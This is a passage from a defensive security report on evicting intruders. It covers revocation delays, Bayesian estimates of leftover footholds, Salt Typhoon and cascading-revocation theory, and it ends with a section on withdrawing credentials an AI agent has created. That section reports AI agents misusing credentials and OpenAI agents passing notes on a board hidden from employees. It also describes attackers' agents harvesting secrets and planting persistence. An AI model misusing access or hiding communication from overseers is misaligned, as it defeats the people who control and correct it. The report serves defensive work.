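|---|---|---|
| Mail, with a token that supports CAE | 40 seconds | 4 minutes 50 seconds |
| Mail, with an ordinary token | 72 minutes | 71 minutes 50 seconds |
| AWS role | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Payroll application | None | Still working after 30 hours |

Measuring only to the first refusal would understate the first mail delay by more than four minutes. The payroll result matters most because the company now knows that it has to end those sessions inside the payroll application. It should find out how and add that step to its emergency procedure.

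A few test runs can easily miss an occasional long delay. If one revocation in ten is slow, three runs will miss the delay 73% of the time (0.9³), and 20 runs will miss it 12% of the time. More runs are worth doing for mail and administrators' tools, where a few extra minutes of access could do the most harm.

During a real eviction, responders can use the longest delay they have measured to decide how far past the command to search the logs and when it is safe to put new secrets in a vault that the intruder's session could read.

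## Judging whether the intruder is gone

At the end of an eviction, someone has to decide whether the incident is over. Some of the evidence is solid. If AWS refuses an old access key, the key no longer works there. Defenders can test every credential on a list this way, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test.

It is hard to show that an intruder has no way back in, because they may have left accounts, keys or malware that nobody has thought to look for. A search that finds nothing does not prove the intruder is gone. Its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a foothold if there was one.

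### What a clean search is worth

Suppose investigators estimate a 30% chance that a foothold remains, and their search would find one 80% of the time. Of 1,000 companies in this position, 300 have a foothold. The search finds 240 of these and misses 60. Assuming it raises no false alarms, it also finds nothing at the 700 companies without a foothold. So 760 companies get a clean result, and 60 of them, about 8%, still have an intruder.

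If p is the chance of a foothold before the search and d is the chance that the search would find one if it exists, the chance of a foothold after a clean result is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

A second, independent search that is just as good would find 48 of the 60 remaining footholds and leave 12. But suppose 45 of the 60 date from before the company's logs begin. A second search of the same logs can't find any of those. If it finds 12 of the other 15, it still leaves 48 footholds.

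| Searches that found nothing | Companies with a clean result | Of these, companies with a foothold | Chance that a foothold remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 300 of all 1,000 | 30% |
| One | 760 | 60 | 7.9% |
| Two independent searches | 712 | 12 | 1.7% |
| Two searches of the same incomplete logs | 748 | 48 | 6.4% |

Even a perfect search of those logs would leave the chance at about 6%. The company would learn more from a different kind of search, such as asking the owner of every existing credential to account for it. The two searches wouldn't be fully independent, because a foothold well hidden from one search is often well hidden from another.

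The 30% and the 80% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on both. If the search would find only half of all footholds, a clean result lowers the chance that the intruder remains from 30% to about 18%. If that chance started at 70% because a skilled spy had held administrator rights for a year, a clean result from the 80% search still leaves it at 32%.

A company can roughly estimate how much its search finds by having a trusted tester add 20 harmless accounts, keys and permissions without telling the searchers. If they find 16, the estimated detection rate is 80%, though with so few items the true rate could easily be between 60% and 90%. The rate is probably lower for a real intruder, who has more time to hide things and may have added some before the logs begin.

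### What each kind of evidence can miss

Testing old credentials gives the firmest evidence but, like CISA's completion checks, covers only what defenders have already listed. The results can also mislead if a network rule blocks the tester's location, because an old key will then appear revoked even though it still works from the intruder's. Testers should therefore confirm that a valid credential works from the same place. They should also try each old credential at every service that used to accept it.

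Comparing systems with a trusted earlier copy can reveal additions that nobody suspected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the security firm's annual report on its investigations, recommends comparing systems with known good ones to find skilled intruders, who avoid leaving the files and addresses that defenders usually search for. But as in the earlier AWS example, the comparison misses anything that is already in the trusted copy or that it doesn't cover.

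For example, Mandiant found an intruder running a hidden virtual machine on a hypervisor, the software that lets one computer host many virtual machines. The hidden machine didn't appear in the hypervisor's own list, so comparing two copies of that list would not reveal it. Another group deleted its malware's files once the malware was running, which left it only in the memory of machines that seldom restarted, where a comparison of files on disk would miss it.

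Rebuilt systems also need checking. Mandiant describes ransomware groups that put backdoors into the templates and management tools a company uses to rebuild its machines, so the recovery restores the intruder's access.

Defenders can also leave a retired account in place, with no permissions and a new password, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. An attempt with the old password is strong evidence that someone still has a copy, once staff have ruled out a forgotten program that still uses it. The intruder may have lost their other access and be trying what they have left, so an attempt doesn't show that they are still inside. A lack of attempts is only weak evidence that the intruder is gone, because someone with working credentials has no reason to try the old password.

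Outside investigators don't share the staff's assumptions about which accounts matter, and they may know the intruder's habits from other victims. Cloudflare brought in an outside firm for an independent review after its 2023 breach. But outsiders usually work from the logs the company already has, so a clean result from them may add as little as the second search in the last row of the table. The company also pays them and may limit what they examine. Readers of their findings should ask which systems and records they could access.

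Weeks without suspicious activity are probably the easiest evidence to overrate. Cloudflare had 27 quiet days between the Okta breach and the intruder's first use of the forgotten credentials.

### How long a patient intruder can wait

*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025. It reports dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before detection.

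| Cases in 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | 14 days |
| The victim's own staff detected the intruder | 9 days |
| An outside body told the victim | 25 days |
| The attacker told the victim, usually in a ransom demand | 7 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |

The overall median time to detection rose from its 2024 level of 11 days, mainly because of long espionage cases and North Koreans who got jobs under false identities. About 11.6% of intrusions lasted more than six months before detection. *Key findings from the 2026 Public Sector M-Trends report and beyond* (Tomlinson and Valerio, 2026) reports that some state-sponsored spies went undetected for more than five years.

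The 14-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long defenders should watch after evicting a spy. If half of all espionage cases take longer than 122 days to detect, 122 days without a detection provide about as much evidence as a search that finds half of all footholds. By the earlier formula, they would lower a 30% chance that the intruder remains to about 18%. CISA's post-eviction plan lasts 60 days, about half as long.

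This comparison is rough. Defenders watch more closely after an eviction, so they might notice a remaining intruder sooner, but the intruder also has more reason to be careful. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, which probably makes spies look less patient than they are. Mandiant's clients called in a specialist firm, so their cases may be more serious than most.

Long intrusions also outlast the logs. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network appliances and virtualisation systems, had an average dwell time of 393 days. Logs that go back 90 days cover less than a quarter of that, and even 360 days of logs would miss the beginning. Mandiant says that without evidence of how an intruder got in, an organisation can be much less confident that it has removed them.

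### How often intruders come back

The rate at which evicted intruders return would be a better starting point for investigators than a guess of 30%. The "prior compromise" figure in *M-Trends 2026* is easy to mistake for that rate, but it counts intrusions in which one group used a foothold that a different group had set up, rather than returns by evicted intruders. Mandiant traced 10% of intrusions with a known starting point to a prior compromise, and 30% of those involving ransomware.

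Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that one group passed access to another in 9% of investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the first group getting in and the second having access was 22 seconds. Defenders who trace only one group's actions could remove everything that group built and leave a second group in place, as OPM did in 2014.

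Older figures from Mandiant come closer to measuring how often attackers return. According to Security Intelligence, the 2013 edition of M-Trends found that 38% of clients suffered another attack after a successful clean-up. In 2017, 56% of customers faced at least one significant attack from the same group or a similar one. These figures combine new attacks with any that used leftover access, so they show that victims remain targets but don't measure how often evictions fail.

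### Salt Typhoon

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon breached at least nine major US telecoms and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians. Two years after the intrusions became public, it is still unclear whether the providers have fully removed the group.

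This was mainly a compromise of network equipment, so most of the Microsoft and AWS measures described earlier would not have affected it. Mandiant tracks a group whose activity is generally consistent with Salt Typhoon's, and found that it breaks in through routers and remote-access devices, then uses their built-in traffic-recording functions to capture network administrators' sign-ins. A provider therefore has to replace the administrators' passwords as well as clean the devices.

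It is also hard to tell whether a device is clean. Malware on network appliances routinely survives standard clean-up and restarts, according to *M-Trends 2026*, the post announcing Mandiant's report (Kutscher, 2026). These appliances have little storage and can't run ordinary security software, so investigators may find few traces even when an intruder is present.

US officials began investigating the Salt Typhoon hack in late spring 2024. On 3 December, they said the intruders were still inside telecoms networks, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that officials didn't know how much access the intruders still had. AT&T declared its networks clear 25 days after the officials' statement, according to Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024).

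The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the officials were describing a whole industry and AT&T was describing its own network. But 25 days is a short time to become confident, given how long spies can go unnoticed.

After months of searching for suspicious activity in 2024, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). This was a very reliable way to end access through that system, but T-Mobile had to rely on its earlier search to judge whether the intruders had any other way in.

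In May 2025 the FBI was still waiting for a sign that telecom companies had fully removed Salt Typhoon from their networks. Brett Leatherman, one of the FBI's senior cyber officials, said that much of the work was "focused on containment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). He later told CyberScoop that the intruders were "largely contained" and "dormant" in telecom networks, in remarks repeated by The Verge Today's *Salt Typhoon telecom hackers are "not actively infiltrating information"*. Dormant intruders can become active again, so this falls short of eviction.

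Some members of Congress were not satisfied that the intruders were gone. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said intelligence agencies were giving him "conflicting" assessments and that he believed the intruders were "still inside", according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell pressed for proof. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, which carries her statement, says the companies had "failed to prove" they had removed the intruders.

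Cantwell's complaint is fair if it means that the companies should show their evidence. A company couldn't prove that it has no hidden foothold, but it could publish how many devices it checked, how it checked them and which ones it couldn't verify. It might have to leave out details that would help the next intruder.

In February 2026, the full removal of the Chinese telecom hackers was still unconfirmed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts* (2026). CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) quoted the FBI's Michael Machtinger as saying that month that the group's threat was "still very much ongoing". He also expected China to keep the stolen data indefinitely, which removing the hackers would not change.

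Federal officials were still describing Salt Typhoon as a threat in September, according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). The group could be a threat from outside without still being inside the same companies, but nothing public has confirmed its full removal since February.

The group may also have easy ways to return. A report written for CISA in June 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecoms networks, and Gallagher reports that CISA withheld it from the public for four years. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the US despite federal crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt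 Typhoon's servers. This is weak evidence that the carrier took part, since internet traffic crosses many networks on its way to a server.

Warner and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2026 that would have government and industry write voluntary security practices for telecoms companies. Independent assessors could certify participating companies. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bill followed the Federal Communications Commission's decision to withdraw safeguards it had adopted after the intrusions. Certification might make future intrusions less likely, but a company could follow good practices and still have an old backdoor on a router.

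### What a closing statement should contain

A useful closing statement describes what staff checked, what they could not check, and who accepts the remaining risk. If a company says only that its network is "clear", readers cannot judge the claim. The company in the earlier example, whose intruder arrived on 1 March and whose logs begin on 3 June, might include these entries in its statement.

| Part | Entry | What the company does next |
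|---|---|---|
| Checked | On 14 November, staff tried all 1,240 exposed credentials at every service that had accepted them, and every attempt failed | Repeats the test in a month |
| Checked | Staff explained all 37 differences between the current accounts, keys and roles and a copy from February | Saves a new copy every month |
| Checked | Staff and an outside firm each searched the logs from 3 June and found no further access | Treats the two searches as overlapping, because both used the same logs |
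| Not checked | Nobody can tell what the intruder did between 1 March and 2 June | Keeps alarms on the retired credentials for two years |
| Not checked | Staff could not verify the software on nine routers | Replaces the routers by 31 January |
| Accepted | The chief operating officer accepts the remaining risk until 31 May | Reviews the decision then, or at once if an alarm goes off |

The dates matter because each check covers the network only as it was that day. The statement should also list any important question investigators failed to answer, such as how the intruder got the first credential or, in Microsoft's case, how Storm-0558 got the signing key.

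Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, warns that a company unable to prove the scope of an intrusion may have to assume and disclose the worst case. A precise list of what the company couldn't check can at least limit that assumption to the systems and dates on the list. Companies may be reluctant to write one, particularly if customers or regulators will read it.

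The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to pay for more work or keep systems offline. The head of security should advise on the decision but shouldn't make it alone, because it is partly a judgment on their own work. Whoever signs the statement should also agree in advance on what would reopen the case, such as an unexplained account or an attempt to use a retired password.

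## What access-control theory says about taking back passed-on rights

Much of the work in the earlier cases would have been easier if the systems had recorded which credential created each of the others. In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out how a system could keep such a record and use it to withdraw a right from everyone who had received it, directly or through someone else.

### Grants as dated arrows

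The record is a delegation graph. Its points are people, programs (including AI agents) and keys, and each grant is a dated arrow. If an administrator creates an access key on 16 September, the graph gains an arrow with that date from the administrator to the key.

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a graph of this kind for System R, an early IBM database. A user who creates a table has every right over it and can grant those rights to others, with or without permission to pass them on. Users can withdraw only the grants they made themselves.

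Revoking a grant should leave the database as it would have been if the grant had never been made. This requires cascading revocation, which database researchers also call recursive revocation.

Suppose the owner of a payroll table has given A and D the right to read it, and every grant in this example includes permission to pass the right on. A grants the right to B at time 10, B grants it to C at time 20, and D also grants it to B at time 30. At time 40, A revokes its grant to B.

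| Time | What happened | What would have happened without A's grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A grants the right to B | Nothing |
| 20 | B grants the right to C | The grant fails, because B has no right to pass on |
| 30 | D grants the right to B | B receives the right for the first time |
| 40 | A revokes its grant to B | B has the right and C doesn't |

B therefore keeps the right it got from D, but C loses access. B can grant the right to C again if C still needs it.

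System R gets this result without replaying history. It deletes A's arrow to B, then finds the earliest remaining date on which B received a right it could pass on, which is 30. It deletes any grant B made before that date and repeats the process for each user who loses a grant.

The dates also prevent users from preserving each other's access after a revocation. Suppose D is not involved, and C grants the right back to B at time 25. If users kept a right whenever someone else still granted it to them, B and C would both keep theirs after A's revocation. Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, a grant B received at 25 can't support the one B made to C at 20, so C loses the right and C's grant to B is removed too. Without this rule, an intruder with two accounts could use each to preserve the other's access.

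In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that System R's original mechanism could deny users rights they should have. If B grants C the same right twice, System R keeps only the earlier date. Suppose B receives a right from A and grants it to C at time 20, then receives the same right from D and grants it to C again at time 35. When A revokes B's right at time 40, the system deletes the grant dated 20 and C loses access, even though B could have made the second grant without A. Fagin's version stores both grants, so C keeps the second one.

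### When someone has stolen an account

Griffiths and Wade assume that nobody is using a stolen identity. Their graph shows which account made a grant, but not whether the account's owner or an intruder was using it.

Suppose an administrator has created 40 accounts, and an intruder uses the administrator's stolen token to create two more. Recursively revoking the administrator's rights would remove all 42 accounts. If the administrator also holds those rights from an older source, revoking only the newer source might remove none of the accounts.

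Griffiths and Wade's optional labels suggest a way round this. A user can attach a label to a grant, and the recipient can pass the right on under the same label. Revoking the labelled grant removes everything passed on under that label, even if the recipient has the same right from another source. If a system automatically labelled each new account with the session that created it, defenders could remove the intruder's two accounts and keep the other 40.

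Even with a complete grant graph, revocation doesn't take back data that C has already read or copied. In System R, it also doesn't take effect immediately, because once the system has checked a user's access, the user keeps it until the current transaction ends. Modern access tokens cause a similar delay.

### Choosing how far a revocation should reach

Recursive revocation can do a lot of damage even when nobody has done anything wrong. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give the example of an employee who no longer needs some rights after a promotion. Removing everything the employee had granted would cut off colleagues and break programs.

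Bertino and colleagues propose a second kind of revocation that doesn't cascade. If A used it in the payroll example, C would keep access and the database would list A as the source of C's right, even though A never granted it. To preserve accountability, they suggest logging who originally made the grant. This log matters during an intrusion, because the change could make it look as if a trusted administrator had given an intruder's account its access.

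They also propose explicit denials, which override a user's rights until someone lifts the denial. A denial on B doesn't affect C's access, much as disabling an administrator's account doesn't disable the keys created with it.

In 2001 Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, which give eight combinations. Cramer and Casini summarise them in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*.

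| Choice | Narrower option | Wider option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the named user loses the right | Global: people who got the right from that user lose it too |
| Dominance | Weak: the user keeps grants from other people | Strong: the user also loses grants from people whose own authority depends on the revoker |
| Resilience | Delete: someone can grant the right again | Negative: a denial overrides new grants until someone lifts it |

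Cramer and Casini find problems with the classification. A weak revocation is supposed to leave other people's grants alone, while a denial overrides them, so combining the two makes little sense. The result of a strong, global deletion can also depend undesirably on timing. Suppose A grants a right to both B and C, then revokes B's. C loses the right if B also granted it to C just before the revocation, but keeps it if B tries to do so just after.

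Cramer and Casini suggest that the reason for a revocation should determine how far it reaches. It makes sense to keep the permissions a user granted if they have changed jobs, but to delete those permissions if the user has abused their rights. An administrator's stolen account falls between these cases, because the company trusts the employee but not everything done in the employee's name. Defenders would probably want a local revocation for grants made before the theft and a global one for grants made afterwards.

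### Whether a right could leak later

A defender may also want to know whether the remaining permissions would let someone regain a right the defender has just removed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" describes permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes users and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it. Owners can usually give away their own rights, so checking for leaks is useful only after leaving out people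 whom the defender trusts not to give rights away.

The proof shows that such a table can act as a computer. Each user represents one memory cell, and the user's rights represent the cell's contents. Each command carries out one step of a program, and a particular right appears only if the program reaches its final state. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will reach its final state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary system will leak the right.

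Procedures exist for some restricted systems. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described one such system in the same year, for which the answer is quick to compute.

| System | Can a procedure always decide? | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Any system the model can describe | No | – |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes | Probably very slow in the worst cases (NP-complete) |
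| No command creates users or files | Yes | At least as hard in the worst cases (complete for polynomial space) |
| Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system | Yes | Time grows in proportion to the system's size |

The one-change restriction is unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the 1976 proof about the difficulty of this case. The result still holds, as does the main theorem.

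The theorem means that no product can take any permission system and always correctly answer whether a right could leak. A product has to restrict the systems it handles, or sometimes give a cautious or uncertain answer. A company can still find out who has access today by reading the permissions themselves, if they are complete. It may also be possible to prove that a particular company's system is safe, which Harrison and colleagues explicitly say their result doesn't rule out.

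A cautious answer is often good enough. Starting from the current permissions, defenders add every right that an untrusted account could obtain under the rules, never remove any, and repeat until a round adds nothing. The process must end because each earlier round adds at least one entry to a permissions table of limited size. For example, a company with 200 accounts, 1,000 resources and five kinds of right can have at most 200 × 1,000 × 5 = 1,000,000 entries.

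The result may include rights that an intruder couldn't get, because some changes would remove a right needed for a later step. But it will include every right that the modelled rules allow an existing account to gain. New accounts need separate treatment, and the simplest is to assume the worst about any untrusted account that can create users and give them rights.

### Access through an intermediary that can be switched off

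Recursive revocation depends on a complete record of grants, but capability systems offer a method that doesn't. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why it is misleading to think, as many researchers did, that nobody can take back a capability after passing it on.

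Suppose a company wants to let a contractor's program read a customer database for a month. It sets up a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the database. The company gives the contractor a capability for the forwarder and keeps a separate control that can switch the forwarder off. The contractor then passes its access to a subcontractor. When the company switches off the forwarder, both lose access, even if the company doesn't know about the subcontractor. The contractor still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the database. Miller and colleagues credit this method, revocable forwarding, to Redell (1974).

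The company can't cut off only the subcontractor, because the contractor uses the same forwarder. Each request also takes an extra step, although some capability systems have reduced this overhead by storing where a forwarder leads.

The method fails if the contractor can get around the forwarder. According to Miller and colleagues, it isn't available in systems where access works like a physical key that people can copy and use directly on the lock. Most of the passwords and cloud keys in this report's cases work much like that. A company can get some of the benefit by keeping the real key in a gateway and giving programs access only to the gateway. If Trivy's workflows had published releases through such a gateway, the attacker could have misused the gateway during the intrusion but would have had no publishing password to steal.

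Even then, a program might use the gateway to create a new cloud key and connect directly with that key, which would still work after the gateway was switched off. The gateway therefore has to refuse requests that create credentials, or keep each new credential itself and let the program use it through another forwarder.

### Stored dependencies and creation logs

Modern databases still use ideas from System R. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, an administrator can revoke a privilege together with those that depend on it. PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* explains that this affects only privileges traceable to the user named in the command, so someone who also received the privilege from another user may keep it. Actian's *Restrict versus Cascade* explains that revocation in its OpenSQL database language also removes dependent privileges by default. Administrators can instead have the database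 refuse the revocation if dependent privileges exist, which warns them before anything breaks.

Databases don't always track the dependencies between grants. Before version 16, PostgreSQL didn't record them for membership of roles, which are named sets of permissions. If an administrator requested a cascading revocation of someone's membership, the people that person had added stayed in the role.

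In the Microsoft and AWS cases described earlier, the link between a new credential and the one that created it is usually recorded only in a log. That record disappears when the log expires, even if the new credential still works. A database that stores the link keeps it for as long as the grant exists.

The main exception is the refresh token, which Entra ID ties to the credential the user signed in with. Deactivating an application, or denying an AWS user all permissions, can also end several kinds of access at once. But these measures affect only the access belonging to that application or user, so applying them to one account doesn't disable a key that an intruder used that account to add to another.

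Defenders can rebuild part of the missing graph of grants by following the logs from one credential to the next, then do the recursive revocation by hand. The graph won't include secrets that an intruder copied from a vault, because copying a secret isn't a grant. For those secrets, defenders still need the separate list of which credentials can read which others.

Cloud providers could record which credential created each new one and show administrators everything that depends on a credential before they revoke it. Administrators could then choose to remove only what an intruder created after stealing a key, and keep the access of a backup program that someone had set up years earlier with the same key. Making every revocation cascade automatically would be a mistake, since even a routine key replacement could shut down the backup program.

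## Taking back authority that an AI agent has passed on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software. A company that gives an agent administrative work may let it create accounts and keys, approve applications, and start subagents to do parts of the job. If the agent goes wrong, the company faces much the same problem as after an intrusion, because the access the agent created can outlive the credential it started with. But the company can prepare for this, because it chooses when the agent starts and which credentials it starts with.

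### Halting the agent and revoking what it issued

Halting an agent can succeed while revoking its authority fails, and vice versa. Halting stops the agent's model from producing output, so the agent takes no further steps. Revoking withdraws the credentials and rights that the agent has already created or passed on.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt it. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the halting system covers every OpenAI research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if the halting system itself goes down.

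The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. Halting a model also doesn't cancel anything it has already created.

Suppose a company asks an agent to set up a test version of its website. The agent starts at 09:00, and at 11:00 an engineer notices that it has given a design firm access to customers' files and stops the agent.

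| What the agent created or passed on | After the halt | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A test user account | Anyone with the password can sign in | Disable the account, then delete it permanently |
| An AWS key for an upload script | The key works and the script may still be running | Stop the script, delete the key and end its sessions |
| A consent grant for the design firm's application | The application can still read the files | Remove the grant and ask the firm what it copied |
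| A subagent on the company's servers | Stops, if the halt covers subagents | Revoke its token as well |
| A subagent run by an outside testing firm | Keeps working | Revoke its access and ask the firm to halt it |
| A job that copies the database every night | Runs again tonight | Turn off the schedule, then delete the job |
| A database password pasted into a chat message | Works for anyone who reads the message | Replace the password |

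The halt stops only the subagent on the company's own servers, and a copy of that subagent's token would still work.

The company also has to decide what revoking an agent means. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) discusses an essay by Michał Piszczek that gives several possible meanings, from withdrawing one token to withdrawing everything the agent created. If the company hasn't chosen one, a revocation command can work as designed and still leave a subagent's key active.

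The safest default is to withdraw everything that the agent and its subagents created during the run. Staff can keep anything the business needs, such as the test website, if they give it an owner and replace its secrets.

Revoking an agent's authority without halting the agent is also risky. An agent whose request fails may try another route, perhaps with a credential that the defenders haven't found. If the company can do both, it should halt the agent first.

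### How an agent differs from a human intruder

A company knows which credential it gave its own agent, whereas investigators of a human intrusion often don't know how it began. The company can log the agent's actions from the start and keep the log where the agent can't change it, which avoids a gap like the 94 unrecorded days in the earlier example. It can also set limits in advance, such as a token that expires after two hours or a ban on creating administrators.

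An agent usually has no reason to hide what it creates, so it will probably give a backup account an obvious name and leave it where staff would look. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left each other notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about.

The agent may use credentials other than the one the company issued. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents, which involved unreleased models, included misused credentials. If an agent finds an administrator's password in a file and creates an account with it, a search that follows only the issued credential will miss that account. If an outsider takes control of an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, the company should investigate as it would any other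 intrusion.

Agents can also create more credentials than a person would. An employee setting up five programs might reuse one key for all of them, while an agent can create a separate key for each in a few seconds. Separate keys are better practice, but responders then have more of them to remove.

Outside firms make recovery harder because a company can withdraw a firm's access to its systems but can't stop the firm's subagents or see what credentials they have created elsewhere. Salesloft Drift's customers had a similar problem when intruders stole tokens that the supplier held.

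Finally, an agent may copy secrets into configuration files, reports or messages. Deleting a file may not be enough, because code repositories keep earlier versions. *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that looks for credentials in emails, chats, documents and screenshots, where ordinary pattern matching works poorly. Defenders can use such a search to identify which secrets to replace. Replacing a secret makes every copy useless, including copies the search missed.

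### What attackers' agents have done

The best public evidence of how fast agents can use and extend access comes from attacks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. ARTEX is an open-source security testing tool in which language models plan and carry out the steps. With a working secret, the attackers' agents could sign in as the application and act inside the victim's tenant.

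Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that Microsoft saw attackers use such secrets from one internet address to enter tenants, starting on 28 October. In one case they took credentials and data from the victim's Azure Key Vaults and storage accounts, and misused its AI services.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, gives timings for one intrusion. Five minutes after an agent started searching GitHub, it began taking data from the victim's Key Vault. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface. The agent corrected them and got in about 28 seconds later, without human help.

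GitGuardian has counted about 45 attack programs of this kind, including variants. Only four have a dedicated scanner for secrets, but the others can search with ordinary commands and web requests. So if a company's agent leaves a working secret in public code, an attacker's agent could find and use it within minutes.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) lists ways attackers' agents kept their access. The agents reset passwords, created administrator accounts, made keys for signing in to servers, and added credentials to existing OAuth applications. Human intruders make the same changes, so the searches described earlier should also find changes made by agents.

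The agents also exploited trust between organisations. According to the FBI, one compromise affecting ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers gave attackers access to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) had already described a state-backed campaign of this type in October.

ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may trigger alerts, but some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The victims couldn't halt the agents, because the attackers ran them. A model provider could close an attacker's account, but ARTEX works with models from several providers, so the attacker could switch to another. The victims therefore had to rely on blocking and revoking access.

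Agents don't always work quickly. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack that used two stolen service principals. The attackers used one to make just over 300 read requests in about 16 hours, or one every three minutes. They later used the other for more than 150 destructive or credential-gathering operations in 35 minutes, or about one every 14 seconds. These included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes.

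An alert during the first 16 hours could have given the defenders time to prevent most of the damage, but once the deletions began, they had only minutes. The attackers also tried to delete databases but failed every time because their requests used an unsupported version of the interface.

### When creation outruns removal

Suppose the company's website agent makes one call every two seconds, about twice the pace of JADEPUFFER's deletions. If revocation takes five minutes, as it often did at Exchange in ERNW's tests, the agent makes 150 calls in that time. If 1% of calls create a credential, the agent will create 1.5 on average, and the chance of at least one is about 78% (1 − 0.99^150).

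If halting the agent took 35 seconds, it would make only 17 or 18 more calls and create about 0.2 new credentials on average. But by 11:00 the agent has already run for two hours, made 3,600 calls and created about 36 credentials, so most of the clean-up involves what it did before anyone noticed the problem.

While it runs, the agent creates 18 credentials an hour. An employee who takes ten minutes to trace and remove each one removes six an hour, so the backlog grows by 12 an hour. Three employees could just keep up. After the agent is halted, one employee could clear all 36 credentials in six hours.

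The backlog grows much faster if every new credential goes to a new subagent that works at the same speed. Each credential then leads to 0.3 more every minute, so it takes 3 minutes 20 seconds to replace itself. In general, creation outruns removal when this product is greater than 1:

calls per minute × share of calls that create a credential × minutes each credential works

The table starts with one credential and gives the average number in the fifth generation after it.

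| How long each credential works | Average number it creates | Average number in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 0.175 | 0.0002 |
| 2 minutes | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 15 minutes | 4.5 | 1,845 |

The times in the table include both finding and disabling a credential. Few real agents would start a subagent for every credential, and one halt that covered every subagent would end the growth at once. The danger is greatest when outside firms run the subagents and the company can't halt them.

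Limiting the credentials an agent can create is more reliable than trying to revoke them faster. If the agent and all its subagents share a limit of ten new credentials per run, defenders have at most ten to remove from each run, however slow they are.

Piszczek proposes multiplying the agent's actions per second by the revocation delay, measured until the last system refuses the agent's access. Lane explains that the product is the number of actions at risk. At 100 actions a second, an agent could take 90,000 actions before a 15-minute token expired. That rate is much faster than JADEPUFFER's deletions, but a large group of subagents might reach it.

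### Standards for agents' identities and tokens

Existing standards solve parts of the problem. RFC 8693, published in 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another to act for a user at a different service. The new token can name both the user and the program, so a log can show that an agent made the request on an employee's behalf. But the standard leaves it up to each implementation whether revoking the original token also revokes the new one, so a company that uses token exchange for its agents can't assume that revocation cascades.

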